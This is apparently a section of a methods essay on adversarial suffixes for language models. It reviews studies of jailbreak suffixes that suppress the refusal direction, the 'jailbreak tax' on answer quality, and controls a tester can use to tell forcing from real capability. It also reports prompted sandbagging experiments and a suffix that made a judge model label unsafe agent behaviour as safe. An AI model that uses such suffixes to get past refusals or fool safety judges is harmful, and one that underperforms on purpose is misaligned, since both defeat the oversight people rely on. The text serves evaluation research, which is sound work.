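Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied why some suffixes work on requests that weren't used to find them. For each of four chat models, they found 100 suffixes on each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

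The most reliable predictor involved the refusal direction. Researchers find this direction by averaging a model's internal states over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Adding it to the model's state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Ball and colleagues defined a suffix's push as the distance it moves the state away from refusal:

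push = a(request) · v − a(request + suffix) · v,

where a is the internal state and v is the refusal direction.

They then fitted a statistical model with several predictors at once. With the other predictors at their average values, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on the other three models. On one of these three, Vicuna, how strongly the request itself triggered refusal had an even larger effect. Movement in other directions had smaller effects, which were positive on two models and negative on two.

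Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so the suffixes that work widely don't seem to depend on the subject of the request. Likewise, the best of Jev's suffixes worked on both sports news and patents.

A suffix that pushes the model towards "no" supplies the answer to a yes/no question, while one that pushes it away from refusal leaves the content of the reply to come from the model.

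### Switching off refusal or forcing an opening phrase

The usual search for these suffixes rewards a reply that starts by agreeing to the request. A suffix could therefore succeed just by forcing the first few words, after which the model continues to comply. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that the most universal suffixes also turn off the model's refusal mechanism.

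They began with a surprising result on Llama 2. Suffixes tailored to single requests succeeded on 34% of 50 requests, but the best of them succeeded on 88% when applied to all 50. The comparison is biased towards the best suffix, because the researchers picked it using the same requests they scored it on. They also acknowledge that the searches vary a lot from run to run. A second result supports their explanation more directly. When they changed the search to also suppress the refusal direction, tailored suffixes went from succeeding on 2% of requests to 58% on Llama 3.

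Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the role of the opening words by starting the reply with an agreement they wrote themselves. Although the suffix was no longer needed to produce that opening, many suffixes found by search still had a higher success rate than meaningless filler. Blocking attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens still made most of these attacks fail. Some other suffixes made the model agree at first and then refuse, so a forced opening is not always enough for an attack to succeed.

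*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reset the refusal signal inside the model to its average value for harmful requests without an attack. This almost completely disabled the four kinds of attack tested, with no observed loss of quality in the model's writing. The attacks evidently depend on a low refusal signal. But the experiment doesn't show that lowering the signal is all the attacks do, because a strong enough refusal signal might stop an attack however it worked.

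### Compliant answers and correct answers

If a suffix only switched off refusal, the model's answers should be as good as if it had never refused. Huang and colleagues' results can't confirm this because their classifier scored replies for harmfulness, not correctness.

A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Many studies had counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no refusal, but *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that the difference between avoiding a refusal and fully jailbreaking the model matters. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies for how fully the model had been jailbroken, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The replies came from 17 methods, including hand-written prompts and translations into rarely used languages.

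Searching the replies for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average. It also ranked the methods in something closer to the reverse of the human order, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Souly and colleagues therefore built an automatic grader that scores each reply as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Its scores were only 0.01 too high on average. They put the gap between the old scores and the human ratings down to a loss of ability, since the methods that overcame refusals also tended to make the models' answers worse.

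A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people can check whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 four-option biology questions. Some models received an instruction to refuse one of these subjects, and others learned to refuse it through fine-tuning. The researchers then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers they obtained. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that was lost:

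tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Only questions the model answered count towards the accuracy after the jailbreak, so refusals don't add to the jailbreak tax. This measure is less informative for methods that rarely work, because the questions on which they succeed may be unusually easy or hard.

Before the researchers taught it to refuse, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters solved 93.9% of the maths problems. Under the worst method, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, accuracy fell by 91% in relative terms, to about 8%. Some of this loss may have occurred because the rewritten problems left out facts the model needed, which can't happen when a suffix leaves the question unchanged.

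When the researchers added an instruction that allowed maths again, the model's accuracy returned to its original level, so it had kept its ability to do maths. The drop in accuracy therefore came from the jailbreaks and not from the training or instruction that made the model refuse.

Greedy coordinate gradient, one of the eight methods, overcame refusals on the maths problems about as often as a method that rewrites prompts, but their taxes were very different. The rewriting method had one of the highest taxes in the study, so greedy coordinate gradient must have reduced accuracy much less with its suffixes. Across all the methods, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

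"The Jailbreak Tax" also found that jailbreaks lowered accuracy when the refusals came from a model's own safety training. The paper reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Two of the jailbreaks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the same problems with unicorns and magic potions.

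These results support part of Huang and colleagues' claim. A method can overcome refusal and leave the model's ability nearly intact, but compliance alone doesn't show that it has done so. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing the refusal direction from inside the model had little effect on its performance, but that jailbreak prompts may reduce performance significantly. A suffix may therefore switch off refusal and disturb the model's reasoning at the same time.

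Correct answers after a suffix overcomes a refusal are good evidence that the model has the ability, as long as it could not have guessed them. Poor answers are weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the suffix may have made them worse. On the biology questions, guessing alone would get 25% right. The 70-billion-parameter model originally got 79.2% right, so a tax of 68% (the share of its original accuracy lost) would leave it no better than guessing.

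### The limits of internal evidence

Internal experiments can rule out some explanations of how a suffix works. Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests with a ready-made opening show that forcing the first phrase doesn't explain all of their suffixes' effects. A tester could also restore the refusal signal and see whether a gain in her model's score disappears. If it does, the gain probably depends on overcoming refusal, and she can check whether the answers to the previously refused questions are better than guesses.

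Measures of influence are less useful for telling forcing from elicitation. Suppose a model answers A if one internal number is positive and B if it is negative. One question sets the number to +1 and another sets it to −1. A suffix that adds 10 to a second, unrelated number has a dominance score of 0.99 on both questions, but the model still answers A to the first question and B to the second. If the suffix adds 10 to the first number instead, its dominance score is about 0.9 on the first question and 1.1 on the second, and the model answers A to both. Both suffixes are highly dominant, but only the one that changes the first number forces the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left its direction for later work.

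Even knowing the direction would not always be enough, because a constant push towards no can also cancel a bias towards yes that was hiding what the model knew. To tell this from forcing, the tester has to look at the model's answers both to questions whose correct answer is yes and to questions whose correct answer is no, which doesn't require access to its internals.

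## Which changes to the questions and answer options expose forcing?

Because a forced answer doesn't depend on the question, a tester can expose it by changing which answer is correct. The tester should run each control with and without the suffix, because many models are biased toward certain answers even without it.

### Balancing the answers and counting them

The tester first makes each answer correct equally often, both in the questions she uses to search for a suffix and in the held-out questions, much as WIKI-UNI did for facts. A suffix that always produces C then scores no better than guessing, whereas one that elicits an ability should still raise the score.

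This step is particularly important for tests written by language models. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models place the correct answer unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions, and that nearly all of them make D correct too rarely. On such a test, a suffix could raise the tested model's score just by steering it away from D.

A suffix can raise the score even on balanced questions by cancelling the model's bias or exploiting clues such as the length of the options.

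The tester then computes accuracy separately for each correct answer letter. A suffix that pushes the model towards C raises accuracy on questions whose answer is C and lowers it on the rest, whereas one that elicits ability should raise accuracy for every letter, or at least not lower it for most of them. The tester should also count how often the model gives each letter. In a small example from *PageRecall* (2026), a system answered 84% of 50 questions correctly but chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Only eight answers were wrong, so at least 14 of the 22 Ds must have been correct. Such counts are therefore hard to interpret without the answer key.

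Low accuracy on one letter can also come from the questions themselves. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) used 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The correct option was something like "all of the above" in 41 questions, and in 37 of those it was option D. When they showed GPT-4.1 mini one option at a time, which makes such options hard to judge, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions whose answer was D. Excluding the "all of the above" questions raised its accuracy to 82.6%.

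### Rotating the options

Rotation removes that problem because every question appears with its correct option in every position. The tester asks each four-option question four times, moving the options round by one place each time. A model that always answers C is then right exactly once per question, so it scores exactly 25% whatever the original answer key was. A model that guesses at random also averages 25%, but it gets all four orders right on only (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, of the questions.

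| Model's behaviour | Average score | Score with the correct option at A, B, C, D | Right in all four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers C | 25% | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% at each | 0.4% |
| Picks the longest option, which is correct on 40% of questions | 40% | 40% at each | 40% |
| Knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest | 70% | 70% at each | 60.2% |

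The third row shows the main weakness of rotation. A suffix that makes the model pick the longest option passes the test, because the model picks the same text wherever rotation puts it.

The position of the correct option still matters in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option under the same letter on every MMLU question and repeated this for each letter. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap between the best and worst letters was 15.3 points with the question alone and 56.9 points when the prompt began with five worked examples. For GPT-5.2, the gap was between 2.2 and 8.1 points across four styles of prompt, but reached 20.8 points on a Chinese version of the test. Asking for step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap for most models, and models that reason at length before answering were nearly unaffected by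 position.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B show that text around a question can greatly strengthen a preference for one letter. A tester who rotates the options without the suffix therefore can't assume that the result still holds with the suffix.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave Llama-3-8B a fixed instruction to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each. The model chose E on 51.2% of the questions, and on 49.9% after Cacioli rotated the options so that different text stood at E. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct option was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly.

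An earlier pilot, *Below-Chance Blindness*, shows how easily such a preference could be mistaken for ability. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, telling the same model to do badly raised its accuracy by 32.7 points.

The effect was much harder to see one question at a time. Cacioli had planned to conclude that the model was following position if it kept the same letter after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. That threshold was too demanding, because a model that ignored the options and drew letters at random in the observed proportions would have repeated its letter only about 30% of the time. The tester should therefore look at the overall distribution of letters as well as individual questions.

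Accuracy can also be even across positions while the answers themselves are unstable. Hanna and Feng found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on MMLU barely depended on where the correct option was, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points across positions, yet rotating the options changed its answer on 22.5% of the questions. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points and the standard deviation fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but its choice still depended on the order on about 53% of the questions, down from 55%. If a suffix had this effect, the tester could conclude that it had made accuracy more even across positions, but not that the model's correct answers now reflected knowledge.

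### New labels

When the options rotate, the letter C and the third position stay together, so rotation alone can't show whether a suffix acts on the letter or the position. To separate them, the tester leaves the options where they are and changes their labels, for example by printing D, C, B, A down the page. If the model's choice moves with the letter, the suffix is acting on the letter. If the choice stays in the same place through both relabelling and rotation, the suffix is acting on position. If the model can answer the question, its choice should follow the option's text through both changes.

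Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, went further and gave every option the same label, a dash. The model had to write out its chosen answer in full, and a separate program matched this to the closest option. They tested this on questions made of random words, each with a randomly chosen "correct" option, so real ability could not raise a score above 25%.

Some models scored above 95% on these nonsense questions when the options were lettered and the prompt included five worked examples. The researchers had moved the correct option to the same position in the examples and the test questions, and the models picked up the pattern. When dashes replaced the letters and the models wrote out their answers, several fell close to 25%, but others stayed around 50%. Removing the letters therefore weakens forcing by position but doesn't rule it out.

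A tester can also run her suffix on nonsense questions. She should count how often the model picks each letter as well as compute the score, because a model that always picks the same letter would score 25%, the same as random guessing.

### Removing the options

In an open-ended version of the test, the model gets only the question and has to write the answer, so a push towards option C no longer helps. If the suffix still makes correct answers more frequent, forcing is a much less likely explanation. However, a suffix can also favour one common written answer, as "consecrated" favoured "bishop".

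Scores usually fall when the answer options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The chatbots answered 86.9% correctly with five options and 70% to 71% without them. The tester should therefore compare open-ended scores with and without the suffix, and not treat the drop between formats as evidence of forcing.

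She also needs a way to grade free text. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer, and its grades agreed with human graders' about as well as the humans' grades agreed with each other. The paper also found that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question, which is another reason to try removing the options.

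Grading open-ended answers can still introduce errors. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) used a model to rate answers about videos from 0 to 100. On the median version of the test, about 80% of the items received an intermediate rating, so the result depended on the researchers' choice of pass mark. An answer that described the right event in unexpected words could also lose credit. A suffix might therefore change the open-ended score just by changing how the tested model words its answers, which would be format repair.

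A gain can vanish when the options are removed even if the suffix wasn't forcing answers, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it and a suffix may work in only one format. For example, the yes/no suffixes for Jev often had no effect when Jev chose between named options.

### Questions whose correct answer flips

Another approach is to change a few words of the question so that a different answer becomes correct. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a group of such variants a contrast set, and counts a model as consistent only if it gets every variant in the set right.

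Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built sets of four questions from two tools and two situations. In one set, the questions are whether a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, and whether an industrial dehumidifier is a wise choice in each. All four questions need the same knowledge, but the correct answer is yes for two and no for the other two. A model forced by a suffix to always give the same answer gets exactly two right in every set. Random guessing gets all four right in one set out of 16 on average.

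*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that make simple comparisons, such as whether one film came out later than another. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

A tester who can see probabilities can also use a pair to check whether the suffix did more than shift the log-odds by a constant amount. Suppose that without the suffix, the model's log-odds of yes are +2.0 for the humidifier in the dry room and +0.5 in the wet room. A constant shift leaves the gap at 1.5, even if it corrects the second answer by cancelling a bias. If the gap grows, the suffix has helped the model tell the rooms apart, through either elicitation or teaching.

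In a yes/no question, the word "yes" is also the affirmative verdict, and it usually comes first when the prompt lists the options. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the effects of word, verdict and position by varying the wording, order and labels independently. The moral dilemmas had no correct answer, so Huang measured consistency on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference.

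Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a bias of −0.91 in the ordinary comparison of "do you approve?" with "do you oppose?". This bias came almost entirely from the word "no" and the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning showed almost no bias in that comparison, but when the answers were A and B, it was biased toward whichever letter stood for the affirmative verdict, with a strength of 0.42. A tester who only flips the question could miss such a bias.

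Dong and colleagues used a similar check, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. Most of the models they tested had been reluctant to recommend using the tool. In four of 16 models, a preference for the word "no" explained nearly all of this reluctance. The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers accounted for that preference.

### Running the suffix without a question

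In the suffix-only control, the tester keeps the suffix, replaces the question with a blank, "N/A" or random words, and records the probability of each answer. If the suffix forces answers, the answer it favours here should also become more common on the real test. If it elicits an ability, the probabilities should change little or become more even. The tester can also calculate the score the model would get on the test by always giving the answer the suffix favours.

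The idea comes from a method for correcting bias. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 examples of short reviews marked positive or negative, followed by "N/A" in place of a new review. The model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although there was nothing to judge. Their method, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty input:

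corrected score of y = p(y | examples, question) / p(y | examples, "N/A").

Each answer's probability is divided by the probability the model gives that answer on an empty input, and the answer with the highest corrected score is chosen. For a review with a 60% probability of being positive, the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes from positive to negative. In practice, each divisor was the average probability from three empty inputs.

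Correcting a bias can greatly improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that, with one prompt, GPT-3 would classify 94% of the reviews correctly if it answered "positive" only when the probability of that answer was above 0.68 instead of 0.5. Across their tasks, contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

The tester can calibrate the model twice, once without the suffix and once with it attached to both the question and the empty input. If the two corrected scores are about equal, the suffix worked mainly by changing the answer prior. If both are high, the model already had the knowledge and the suffix removed a bias. If both are near chance, the gain came from forcing.

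This control works only if the empty input is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence follows from a question. When both were replaced with "N/A", the model leaned towards answering that the sentence followed, apparently because the two matched. Tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing have the same problem. The control would also miss a suffix that forces an answer only when a real question is present.

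In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found that contextual calibration raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes/no questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four groups of MMLU questions. They propose using real questions instead, averaging each answer's log-probability over about 100 questions with balanced answers, then subtracting that average from the answer's log-probability on every other question.

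These corrections rarely carried over from one prompt format to another. A correction taken from another format kept at least 80% of the benefit in only 65 of 624 pairings. A suffix also changes the prompt, so the tester should recompute the correction with the suffix in place.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, puts this distinction into numbers. For a yes/no test, the hit rate H is the share of yes-questions that the model answers with yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of no-questions that it answers with yes. The two measures are

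sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds of question apart. A positive c means that it is reluctant to say yes.

The table shows an invented test with 100 yes-questions and 100 no-questions.

| | Yes-questions answered yes | No-questions answered yes | Accuracy | d′ | c |
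|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 30 | 2 | 64% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| First suffix | 78 | 22 | 78% | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| Second suffix | 78 | 2 | 88% | 2.83 | 0.64 |

The first suffix raises accuracy by 14 points but leaves sensitivity almost unchanged. It makes the model more likely to say yes, so knowledge the model already had shows up in its answers. If the suffix shifted the model twice as far toward yes, the model would say yes to 98 of the yes-questions and 70 of the no-questions, and accuracy would return to 64%. The second suffix makes the model better at telling yes-questions from no-questions, which the same shift toward yes on every question can't do.

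Ordinary prompts seem to mostly affect bias. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested eight kinds of instruction on 13 models, treating refusal as the "yes" answer and unsafe requests as the questions where "yes" is correct. After they set aside variation from other factors, the kind of instruction accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in bias and 8% in sensitivity. Every model refused more readily when instructed to refuse than when instructed to answer.

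Dong and colleagues changed the bias directly by adjusting models' internal states and by training models to imitate their adjusted versions. Neither method significantly changed sensitivity. Among the trained models, accuracy rose for those that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready to act.

If a model answers yes to everything, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1 and z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This correction gives such a model a d′ of zero when the test has equal numbers of yes-questions and no-questions, but about 0.3 when it has 70 yes-questions and 30 no-questions.

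The formulas also assume that the model's evidence varies equally for yes-questions and no-questions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this was untrue of every model it tested. Equal variation would give a slope of 1 when z(H) is plotted against z(F), but the slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. For example, a model might have a slope of 0.6, with z(H) = 1 + 0.6 z(F). Making it more reluctant to say yes, so that its false-alarm rate falls from 50% to 10%, would raise d′ from 1.0 to 1.5 although only the bias has changed.

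A tester who can see probabilities can avoid this trap by ranking all the questions by their log-odds of yes, then calculating how often a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is yes ranks above a randomly chosen one whose correct answer is no. Adding the same amount to every question's log-odds doesn't change the ranking.

### A drop that may be a change of constant answer

Soor and colleagues show how a study can guard against biased labels and still leave room for forcing. They searched for suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens that lower accuracy on several tasks at once. They banned label words such as "yes" from the suffix, and they subtracted a score for a null prompt, meaning a prompt without the question. With the answer prefix "The answer is:", their calibrated score for a label is

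log p(label | question, suffix, prefix) − log p(label | prefix).

The ban doesn't prevent forcing, because other words can favour a label too, as "nobody" did with "contradiction". The null prompt doesn't prevent it either, because it leaves out the suffix along with the question. If the suffix makes "no" more likely on every question, the whole shift appears in the first term of the calibrated score. The second term is the same with and without a suffix, so it cancels out when Soor and colleagues report how much a suffix changed that score. Keeping the suffix in the null prompt would have removed a shift that was the same on every question.

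The results for Phi-1.5, a small model, suggest that such a push may have occurred. The table shows its accuracy on three tasks when given no worked examples. The model must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

| Task | Accuracy without a suffix | Change with 4, 6 and 10 tokens | Accuracy with a suffix | One minus the accuracy without a suffix |
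|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.73 | −0.453 each time | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| RTE | 0.57 | −0.141 each time | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| SST-2 | 0.71 | −0.289 each time | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Three different suffixes are unlikely to disturb the model's understanding by exactly the same amount. The figures for MRPC and RTE would make sense if the model switched from one constant answer to the other. If Phi-1.5 answered yes to every MRPC question without a suffix and no to every question with one, the two accuracies would be the shares of questions whose correct answers are yes and no, which add up to 1.

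The exact numbers fit this explanation. All the changes that Soor and colleagues report without worked examples are multiples of 1/128, so each test probably had 128 questions. On RTE, Phi-1.5 would then have gone from 73 correct answers to 55, which add up to 128. On MRPC, it would have gone from 93 to 35, which also add up to 128, or from 94 to 36.

TinyLlama, another small model, also scored 0.73 on MRPC and 0.57 on RTE without a suffix, as would happen if both models always gave the more common answer. When the prompt included four worked examples, Phi-1.5 scored 0.69 on MRPC, and none of the three suffixes changed its accuracy. The unchanged accuracy could mean that the model resisted the attack, as Soor and colleagues interpret it, or that it gave the same answer every time.

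The SST-2 figures don't add up to 1, so the model probably wasn't already giving a constant answer on that dataset. The suffixes may have made it give one, which would explain why all three lengths had the same effect.

All of this is an inference from accuracy figures, and counting how often the model gives each label would test it. If the model switched from always giving one answer on MRPC to always giving the other, its accuracy would fall from 100% to zero on questions where the first answer is correct and rise from zero to 100% on the rest. If the suffix instead reversed each of the model's answers, overall accuracy would fall by the same amount, but the model would still give a mixture of answers.

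If the counts showed a switch, balanced accuracy would be 50% both with and without the suffix. The suffix would have cut accuracy by 45 points without removing any ability, and a suffix that caused the opposite switch would raise accuracy by the same amount without eliciting any ability.

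## Which comparison suffixes and comparison models are needed?

Changing the questions tests only whether the model's answers depend on them. The tester also needs to try other suffixes to check whether the searched string caused a gain, since almost any string of the same length might have raised the score as much. Running the same search on models that lack the ability shows what it can achieve without that ability.

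| Comparison suffix | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| None | The total change, from whatever cause |
| Neutral text of equal length | The effect of extra tokens |
| Random tokens | The effect of strange text before the answer |
| Best of many random suffixes, with the same search budget | The effect of picking a winner |
| Plain written instruction | What the model does when simply asked |
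| Suffix optimised on shuffled answers | Gains that don't need the right answer attached to the right question |
| Suffix optimised for a chosen wrong answer | How easily the search can force an answer |

She should put all of these in the same position and score them on the same held-out questions.

### Extra tokens as extra computation

A language model does a fixed amount of computation at each token, and later tokens can use the results. Even a meaningless suffix might therefore help, by letting the model do more computation before it answers.

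Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that filler text can help a model solve a task. They trained a small model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. The model learned to solve the task perfectly with a row of dots before the answer, but failed without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions whose steps could all run in parallel. Earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from such filler, so a tester in 2024 could reasonably have ignored the effect.

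In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems with no written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well. Greenblatt compared the results problem by problem, and the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

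Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains on other tasks. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, which makes sense if the model uses those tokens to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at the filler tokens from one addition question into another. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases, so its internal state at the dots contained information about the particular question.

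Extra computation isn't the whole explanation, however. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points from filler tokens. In one experiment they prevented the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, and a gain in multiplication remained. The model can't have used those tokens to work on the problem, and they suggest that the filler may have changed how the model spread its attention.

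They also found that the kind of filler matters. Of the 17 kinds they tried on one Qwen model, those that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. On a larger Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of using its short answer format. Similarly, Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when the prompt included a count to 100, but rose to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem instead.

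A tester who compares her suffix with a single neutral text could pick one that lowers scores more than most, which would make her suffix look better than it is. It is safer to try several neutral texts and compare against the one that scores best on the training questions. If that text does as well as the searched suffix, the gain may still be elicitation, because the answers depend on the questions and the knowledge comes from the model, but the gain is not due to the suffix's particular string.

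If a suffix has a larger effect than neutral text of the same length, that rules out length as the cause, but the suffix could still be forcing the answer. In one *FlipJev* test, Jev judged records of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, and the search found a suffix written as a reviewer's note stating that the behaviour was safe. This suffix moved Jev's score towards "safe" by more than 0.05 on all 30 held-out records, while neutral text of the same length did so on at most two.

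### How lucky can a useless suffix be?

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 suffixes on 100 four-option questions, and the model guesses at random with every one of them. Each score has an average of 25% and a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 4.33 percentage points.

If we treat the scores as independent draws from a normal curve, the highest of 1,000 will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. We should therefore expect the best suffix to score

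25 + 3.24 × 4.33 ≈ 39%.

An exact calculation, instead of the normal approximation, gives the best of the 1,000 suffixes a score of just under 40% on the 100 questions. On new questions its score will fall back to 25%. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the best suffix would score about 29%.

Real scores aren't independent, because a model tends to get the same easy questions right whatever the suffix. This usually makes the effect smaller. But a search with greedy coordinate gradient tries hundreds of thousands of suffixes, so there are many more chances for one to score well by luck.

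Even with held-out questions to remove the luck, the suffix needs to be compared with random strings, because some random strings really do raise scores. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, drew 160 strings of random tokens for each task and put each one between a text and its label. They kept the string that did best on 64 labelled examples, then scored it on separate test data. The table gives average accuracy over nine classification tasks.

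| Model | "Answer:" | "Let's think step by step" | Random string, not selected | Best of 160 random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 41.4% | 45.1% | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 64.9% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 81.9% |

On average, the selected random strings beat "Answer:" by 10% in relative terms and came within 1% of methods that use a language model to propose and refine prompts. A tester who gets a six-point gain on Llama 2 from an elaborate search should therefore check whether selecting among random strings would give the same gain. Unselected random strings are too weak a comparison, since they averaged below "Answer:" on all seven models in the main results.

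Lu and colleagues' figures also show how luck can inflate a selected string's score. In sorting news stories by topic, one string chosen for Llama 2 7B scored 92.2% on the 64 examples. Strings chosen this way averaged 80.7% on the test data, barely above the 80.2% for "Answer:". If all 160 strings had a true accuracy of 80% and their scores were independent, we would expect the best to score about 92% on 64 examples.

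Lu and colleagues' result on school maths problems is less convincing than their classification results. With Mistral 7B, random strings averaged 37.8% and the best of them 47.3%, compared with 38.3% for "Let's think step by step". The scores for single strings are multiples of 1/64, so each run probably used 64 problems. If they chose and scored the strings on the same problems, as their description suggests, luck could explain the whole gain over "Let's think step by step".

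For a fair comparison, the random search should have the same budget as the gradient search. If greedy coordinate gradient tests 256,000 candidates on 25 questions each, the tester should score 256,000 random suffixes on the same 25 questions, rather than only 160, and take the best. She then tests both winners on held-out questions, and the difference in their scores is what the gradient contributed. This difference doesn't separate elicitation from forcing, because picking the best of many random strings can also select one that happens to favour the common answers.

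If the search started from a meaningful phrase, she should test that phrase too. *FlipJev*'s search on emails started from a phrase that flipped 2 of 30 held-out emails by itself, compared with 14 after the search.

### Why scrambling the suffix settles little

An obvious comparison is to shuffle the suffix's own tokens. If the gain disappears, that doesn't by itself show that the suffix elicited ability, because a suffix that forces answers can also depend on word order. Jev's suffixes pushed its answers towards "no", yet they needed particular words in a particular order, and no altered version flipped the answers for more than 4% of the held-out documents.

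The order of filler can affect a model's accuracy. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the numbers or letters in their filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the one-fact addition questions levelled off about ten points lower than with the ordered sequences. The numbers from 1 to 100 contain no more information about the facts in the questions when they are in order than when they are scrambled. The lower accuracy therefore shows that order matters, which we would expect under either explanation.

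### A plain instruction

The tester can also use a plain instruction as the suffix, such as "Choose the option that is actually correct." Nobody has fitted this sentence to an answer key, so it can't encode the most common answer letter in the training examples. If it produces the same gain as the searched suffix, elicitation becomes much more plausible, and she can report the result without the searched string.

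One instruction is a poor test. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, "Let's think step by step" did worse than "Answer:" on six of seven models and no better on the seventh. The models had to give a label immediately after the phrase, so they could not write out any reasoning. The tester should write several instructions that suit the way she reads off the answer. Picking the best one on the training questions introduces a small selection effect of its own.

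### Control tasks and shuffled answers

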